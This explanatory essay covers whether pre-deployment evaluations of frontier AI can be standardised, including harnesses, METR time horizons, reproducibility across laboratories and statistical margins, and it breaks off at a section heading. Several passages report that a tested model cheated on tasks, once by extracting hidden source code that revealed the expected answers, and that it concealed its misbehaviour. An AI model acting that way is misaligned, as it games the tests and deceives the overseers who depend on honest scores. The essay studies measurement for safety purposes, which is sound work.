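# Can the Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI Be Standardised?

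## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what could be standardised?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its public release. Such tests now accompany most launches of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time and include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Testers give the model questions or tasks, record what it does, and infer what it might do after release, such as help a novice with a biological weapon or break into a company's network. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the usual cycle, in which developers test, fix what they can, test again, and then decide whether to release the model.

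Current pre-deployment evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology", according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. A standard could remove a little or most of this variation, depending on which parts of a test it covers.

### The parts of a test

An evaluation has six parts, and a change in any of them can move the result.

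The first is the model version, since a developer may hold several versions of what it sells under one name. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions (METR, 2026). The second is the task set, which is the questions or assignments given to the model. A fixed task set with a scoring rule is a benchmark. The third is the harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. A language model by itself only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions, for instance by running a command and returning the output.

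The budget limits how many attempts and how much time, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the model may use on a task. The grader determines whether an answer or a piece of work succeeded, and may be an answer key, a script, a person or another AI model. Finally, the rule of analysis turns the graded attempts into one published number. It covers details that matter a great deal, such as whether a refusal counts as a failure.

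### From a question to a score

The simplest evaluations are question-and-answer benchmarks. A commonly used one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It is called a "proxy" because the questions test knowledge close to what a malicious actor might want. The harness puts each question and its options into a prompt, the model picks an option, a script compares the choice with the answer key, and the tester reports the share of correct answers.

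Even here the tester has choices to make. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 700 correctly, gets 200 wrong and refuses 100 because of its safety training. Its score is 70% if refusals count as errors and 78% if the tester drops them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends separating refusal from inability, prompting every model in the same way, and dealing with contamination, where questions or answers in the training data raise a model's score.

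Developers usually interpret the score by comparing it with another model's. If a new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older model that its developer judged safe to release, the developer can treat that as evidence of acceptable risk. If it does better, the developer can use two more intensive kinds of assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes. One tests for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The other simulates a long stretch of the feared scenario from end to end. Developers do not always carry out these assessments in this order.

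### From a task to a time horizon

Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps, are more complicated. The best-known measure of an agent's ability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

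Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold gain as the target, takes eight hours. These durations come mainly from skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in all. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow worker than an ordinary average. Where no timings existed, researchers estimated the length. More of the longest tasks now lack human timings. In the January 2026 version, which has 228 tasks, METR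 (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks its results, describes how the group measures a model. Staff first try the new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Scoring is automatic, and a threshold based on human performance converts any graded scores to pass or fail. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut the tester did not intend. Several people review the flagged runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

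The last step is a curve. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit supplies *h* and β. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β tells how fast success falls away as tasks lengthen. To find the 80% horizon, one solves σ(*x*) = 0.8, which gives *x* = ln 4, and so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β. The team found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

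In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting that had affected its measurements. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

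METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the rule for analysing the runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same type of harness, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

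By then the tasks were becoming too easy, and METR warned that they could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published a successor in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them; the researchers found none of the designs useful. Such a task needs an expert grader, so a standard for it would have to cover human judgement as well as software.

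### Four things a test can be about

WMDP and the time horizon both measure capability, or what a model can do. A developer also needs to know whether its safeguards hold, how the model tends to behave, and how much it helps the people who use it. Each question requires a different test set-up.

In a capability test, the tester tries to find the upper limit of what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing before the developer adds safeguards, using every available means of raising performance, including further training. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. In a safeguard test, the safeguards are on and the tester tries to get past them, mostly with cleverly worded prompts. The tester needs to repeat this test whenever the developer changes the safeguards, trains the model further or gives it a new tool.

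Tests of tendencies measure how often a model behaves in a certain way when it could do otherwise. METR noted two examples in GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change this rate. Finally, an uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. One group works with the model and a control group works without it, perhaps with web search alone. The difference in their success estimates how much the model adds to the risk.

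No single configuration can therefore serve as the standard test. A model with its safeguards on may refuse the biology questions and appear to lack the knowledge being tested, but testing it without them can reveal little about how well the public version resists misuse.

### Who tests today

Developers do most of the testing and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. NPR found that the cards often give little detail about how the testers reached a result.

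Third-party evaluators test models from outside the company, under agreements with the developer. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement, ten business days of access and five tasks. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Some outside evaluators now get much deeper access. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an 11-week METR study of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic has also agreed to host embedded evaluators, who will have nearly the same access as an employee.

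Governments also test frontier models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center became CAISSI in autumn 2026. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and, according to MeriTalk, has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened or absent safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The count is evidence that a government can run evaluations in some volume, but the announcement gives no methods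 or scores, so readers can't tell from it whether any two evaluations were comparable. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models, and it built Inspect, the open-source test software that METR adopted for its January 2026 suite.

### Four levels of standard

A standard could reach into this practice to different depths.

The shallowest level of standardisation covers reporting. Testers keep their own methods but disclose the same facts about them. AEF-1, which several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, is partly a standard of this kind, with questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. A standard for procedure goes further and sets out how to run a test. CAISI has moved in this direction by seeking public comment on draft best practices for automated benchmark testing (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements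 With 3 Companies*). AEF-1 also touches on procedure, since it describes 20 business days as often the minimum for an independent evaluation.

Under a standard for test content, everyone would use the same tasks. The closest thing today is developers' habit of using some of the same benchmarks. In 2025, developers commonly used WMDP and LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research, though no rule required either.

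The most ambitious level of standardisation is a common pass mark, a threshold that a model must not cross without agreed precautions. Such thresholds exist, but each company sets its own. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's threshold for a similar danger is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

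The higher levels depend on the lower ones. If a regulator set a limit at a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass with cheating counted as failure and fail under either of the other two rules, so the limit would be meaningless until somebody standardised the procedure. A reporting standard would not need that agreement, because it would only require the tester to publish all three figures.

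### Four demands

At any level, a standard is only as good as the tests under it, and those have to meet four demands.

Tests should be repeatable, so that the same team gets the same result under the same conditions. Reproducibility is a stricter requirement, under which different teams should get the same result using their own equipment. Tests should also be statistically sound, with enough tasks and runs to support the conclusion. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

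A test can return the same precise number every time and still measure the wrong thing, so its validity has to be judged separately. In its January note on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and attributed the gap partly to poor perception. A software score therefore cannot be used as a measure of general ability. Somebody other than the tester and the developer should also be able to check the tests. However, publishing the tasks for inspection can make a test less valid, because the next model could be trained on them.

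Medical trials are the usual standard of comparison because drug regulators have long faced a similar problem. The maker has a stake in the result, and the public cannot judge the product for itself. Medical trials therefore constrain testers before the data arrive, with measures such as a written protocol and a control group. Uplift trials already use control groups.

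## Does the same test give the same result twice, and in two laboratories?

A language model rarely gets exactly the same score twice, even when the tester changes nothing between runs. Some of the variation comes from the model's answers, some from the computers that run it, and some from choices that two laboratories make differently without noticing. Researchers have measured several of these sources separately, but they know much less about how far two laboratories' results differ when all the sources are combined.

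### Chance in the answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. The higher the temperature setting, the more often the software draws unlikely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. In an agent test, one different token early on can lead to a different command and change the result from failure to success.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus used three models and two harnesses to collect 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Most papers run each task once. If the researchers had done the same, the score would have varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they reported. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points. A claimed improvement of two or three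 points may therefore be noise.

The variation at temperature zero comes largely from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with the server's load, affects how the software splits up its sums. Willison (2025) quotes a paper by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all model services are unpredictable. A rounding difference affects the choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

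Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. *The Unseen Variable* reports that all 1,000 answers were identical after the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this method.

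So engineers can remove this source of variation, but only if they control the servers, which outside testers who reach a closed model over the internet do not. Removing it also hides information from the tester. Suppose an agent would succeed on a task in about half of all attempts. With fully deterministic software, it will either always succeed or always fail on one exact prompt, so repeating the run will never reveal how close the result was.

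### Changes behind an interface

An outside tester usually cannot see what runs behind a developer's interface. The developer can update the model, add a filter or quantise the model (store its numbers less precisely to save memory) without changing the product name. It is difficult to measure the effect of such changes from outside, because a changed score may be the only sign that anything happened. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates also varied with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly in heavy traffic, though the company's engineers did not formally measure this.

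A tester can at least rerun some old tasks before each new test. A large jump in their scores would suggest that the service had changed.

### Prompts and graders

An agent's accuracy can change when the same instructions are worded differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Most of the same agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, which makes their sensitivity to wording more surprising.

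Government testers have found differences of a few percentage points between prompts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. On a set of computer-security tasks, one model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one prompt that added instructions on reasoning, and to 62.8% with another. A second model's rate fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. However, when the team analysed all its test variations together, it found no significant effect of the prompt, so part of these drops may be due to chance.

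The grader also adds variation, and even an answer key can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because an earlier team had found errors in them.

A grader that is a language model is harder to check. The Network compared two such judges with human annotators on whether agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language of the task, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. In some of these cases, an agent began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans counted that as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed the agent because it had not finished the task. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, though they were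 stricter in Mandarin. A lenient judge raises the overall safety score, and running the test more times does not correct this.

The human annotators also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced doubtful cases into pass or fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Some of the measured disagreement between the annotators and the judges is therefore about what the test counts as safe.

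### The machine under the agent

Testers usually run an agent in a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic found out how much this allowance matters when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match those on the official leaderboard.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict enforcement and 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

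Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. Scores barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With more than that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit can therefore change which AI model scores highest.

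The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups. It also recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off for each task, close enough together that scores at the two limits differ only by noise. This recommendation would be easy to write into a standard. However, the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own models, and the company has not rigorously tested others.

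Sometimes the environment does not work at all. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

Small mistakes in a task can also make a model seem less able than it is. In one of the Network's security tasks, the prompt referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". That mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. On the same benchmark, a keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, though the faults may have lowered the scores.

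### How consistent agents are

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. To check this, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research and handling files. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and left reasoning models at their default settings.

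For each task, they took the share *p* of successful runs and calculated

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and then averaged over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give only 0.04. Imagine two agents that both have an average score of 80%. One solves the same 80% of tasks every time and has a consistency of 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, and its consistency over many runs is 0.36. A developer can find and fix the first agent's weak spots, but the second may fail anywhere.

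With only five runs, this measure slightly overstates consistency. An agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.2, although its true consistency is zero. Even so, the researchers found low consistency across all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and the number of tokens they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved much less than accuracy.

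The results come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might produce a different pattern. Four outside readers also found a mistake in the consistency formula in an earlier preprint, which they could check because the researchers had published the formula.

In the Network's security tests, two models each attempted 79 tasks ten times. One model had mixed results on 45 tasks and the other on 39, so a single attempt could have gone either way on about half the tasks.

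In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University's reliability researchers asked CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its draft testing practices. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argue that repeated runs also show how predictably a model fails, which matters because an agent that fails unpredictably poses a different problem from one with known weaknesses.

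### METR measures again

For the January 2026 version of its time horizons, METR added tasks and changed or removed others that were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. It also replaced Vivaria, the test software it had built, with Inspect. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

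This is only mildly reassuring. The intervals are wide, so an estimate can move a long way and still fall inside them. METR also changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each change affected the results.

The March correction did not change the tasks. METR (2026) had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted values of a statistical model from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Recent models complete most of the tasks, so there are few failures from which to estimate where their success rate starts to fall, and the result depends more on the assumptions behind the curve.

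How much a 20% reduction matters depends on how the result is used. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper. At that pace, a 20% reduction equals about five weeks of progress, which hardly affects the long-term trend. But it could move a model across a regulator's pass mark without anyone running another test.

### Three joint exercises

METR's revisions come from one team. The best evidence for a comparison between laboratories comes from the International Network, which has run at least three joint exercises.

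In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that each could run for itself. All three used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The table gives the results from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

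| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes.)

On GSM8K, the Singapore and United States teams' scores initially differed by 6.5 points, although both teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. They shared their code and output logs and traced the gap to different methods of extracting the final answer from the model's text and different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they aligned these details, the scores differed by 0.2 points.

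The scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed because the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, though each has a stated margin of less than half a point. Those margins don't measure how much the score would change in another laboratory.

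A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025).

The third exercise moved on to agents, and one of its two parts dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes translated tasks and graded the results. Average safety pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Each model was run only once in each language, and differences in translation and grading affected the comparison. For example, Canada's team found that agents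 often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, mainly because they could not operate the translated tools. The report gives two figures for the stronger model's overall pass rate in English, 57% in Canada's analysis and 60% in France's.

In the other part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and Intercode, benchmarks in which an agent solves security puzzles to find a hidden string of text. They agreed on a baseline, and each institute then varied particular settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Temperature mattered only for Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the setting rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F's scores hardly changed, probably because its other settings already excluded the least likely tokens. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore not fix the amount of randomness.

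The report's list of key findings mixes up these two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error, so a tester who relied on either would worry about temperature for the wrong model.

Three institutes ran the security tests, but their results do not show how much the choice of laboratory matters. The statistical analysis included terms for the model, benchmark, token use, tools, prompt and temperature, but not for the institute that ran the test.

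### What a round robin would measure

Measurement scientists have a standard method for finding that missing quantity. In a round robin, also called an interlaboratory study, several laboratories receive identical samples and measure them repeatedly under one written protocol. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, sets out how to design such a study and analyse the results. Its basic model for a single result *y* is

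*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

where *m* is the average over all laboratories, *B* is the amount by which one laboratory tends to be high or low, and *e* is the random error of a single run. If *B* has a standard deviation of σ_L and *e* has one of σ_r, then the standard deviation of results from different laboratories is

σ_R = √(σ_L² + σ_r²)

The standard deviation of the difference between two such results is √2 times σ_R, the standard deviation of a single result. For 95% of pairs, the difference will be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ_R, or about 2.8 σ_R, which ISO 5725 calls the reproducibility limit.

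Suppose that repeated runs of a hypothetical benchmark in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that laboratories differ from one another with a standard deviation of 4. The reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R, is then √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 points, and the reproducibility limit is about 12. Two runs in the same laboratory would normally differ by less than 6 points, but one laboratory could report 70% and another 81% for the same model without either having made an obvious mistake.

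More runs would barely help. Even if each laboratory averaged ten, the limit would still be about 11 points, because averaging reduces random variation but not a laboratory's tendency to score high or low. To reduce that tendency, the laboratories have to find out what they do differently, as the three institutes did on GSM8K.

The invented figure of 4 points is plausible. The three SQuAD 2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7, although this spread comes from the institutes choosing to write different prompts. On GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 3.4 to 0.9 once the teams aligned their methods.

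None of the three exercises was a full round robin, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on a frontier model. In the first, which came closest, three laboratories tested one model on the same questions, but they had not agreed on a single protocol beforehand. Three laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread between laboratories reliably. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the true spread could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Studies under ISO 5725 commonly use 8 to 15 laboratories.

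For a model that is still unreleased, each of those laboratories would need access to the same version in the short time before launch.

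## How many tasks and runs does a sound result need?

Even if all laboratories followed one protocol exactly, a score would be uncertain, because a test contains only some of the tasks a model might face and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians have long had formulas for this uncertainty, and they work for AI tests with few changes. They show that many tests are too small to support the conclusions people draw from them.

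### The margin on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic methods for language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The tester wants to know the model's average score on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the score on a sample typically falls from that average. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, then

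SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true average, so testers usually report the score plus or minus that amount as a 95% confidence interval. If a model passes 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, or 800.

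Running each task several times also helps, but only up to a point, because repeated runs average out a model's inconsistency on each task without adding new tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

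Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model's answers more consistent. Suppose the model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single run is the same as before, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1.

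### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula for the standard error assumes that the tasks are independent, but test builders often make several tasks from one source, such as a passage of text or a software project. A model that does well on one of these tasks will probably do well on the others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if tasks from the same source are no more alike than any other tasks, and 1 if they always give the same result. When every source supplies *m* tasks, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

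design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the 200 tasks come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 tasks give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √3.7, from about 6 points to 12, and a score of 70% is compatible with anything from 58% to 82%.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for related questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the adjustment raised the standard error by 10%. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the adjustment raised it by 88%. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the adjustment tripled it.

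Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing the same number of problems from fewer sources. One experiment tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants from each of its school mathematics templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

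Software projects differ much less than mathematics templates do. Qiu found that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

A tester who has used tasks from too few sources cannot reliably correct for this using the same results. One common correction resamples whole sources to see how much the score changes. With tasks from two software projects, the corrected intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did, because results from a single project cannot show how projects differ. Qiu estimated the correlation from other systems' results on the same benchmark instead, and those intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Ten earlier submissions were enough to plan the test of a typical new system, and three were nearly as good.

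A reporting standard could require testers to publish the result for each task and the number of sources, which would take little extra work and help the next tester plan. However, Qiu's correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With ten templates, its intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. This kind of score matters for safety because a malicious user can also try many times.

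### When the test is small

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers should not use the rule with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of models whose true success rates they had set. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

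The rule fails most obviously when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If it passes all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a score of 100% with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927 that needs one line of code, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. For small tests with groups of related questions, the only reliable method they tried was a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups.

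Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, so the disagreement is mainly about small ones. Small tests are becoming more common because good expert-written tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Still, at 100 questions the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of sources. The wrong formula reduced coverage from 95% to 92.5% in the simulations, while taking all the problems from ten templates reduced it to 51% in Qiu's experiment.

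### Telling two models apart

A developer that compares a new model with an older one needs to know the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. The number of tasks required is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single task. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives a power of 80%.

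If two models both score around 70% on separate sets of tasks, *V* is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42, and detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly 3,700 tasks per model. With 200 tasks each, the smallest difference the test would detect with 80% power is 13 points, and it would miss a real 10-point difference about 40% of the time. If a developer reports "no significant increase" in a dangerous skill after a test of this size, the skill may still have increased a good deal.

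A paired comparison, in which both models attempt the same tasks, needs fewer tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's. If the two models' results have a correlation of *r*, *V* is multiplied by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number of tasks needed from 3,700 to about 1,800.

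Inconsistent answers weaken the correlation, so pairing works best with repeated runs. The table applies Miller's formula to two models whose chances of success across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Tasks needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model, one run per task | 4,360 |
| Same tasks, one run per task | 3,630 |
| Same tasks, ten runs per task | 1,020 |
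| Same tasks, unlimited runs | 730 |

(The starting figure is higher than 3,700 because these models average 50%, where the variance of a pass-or-fail result is greatest.)

Miller gives 969 questions for the last case, but he made a slip in the calculation. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, and he used 1/9. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since few testers can afford even ten runs of every task.

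When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it checked the effect of the change by running five models on the same tasks with both programs. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (39 to 150), so the intervals largely overlapped. But a paired comparison of success rates, task by task, found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, an effect that the separate intervals were too wide to show.

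### This benchmark, or questions like it

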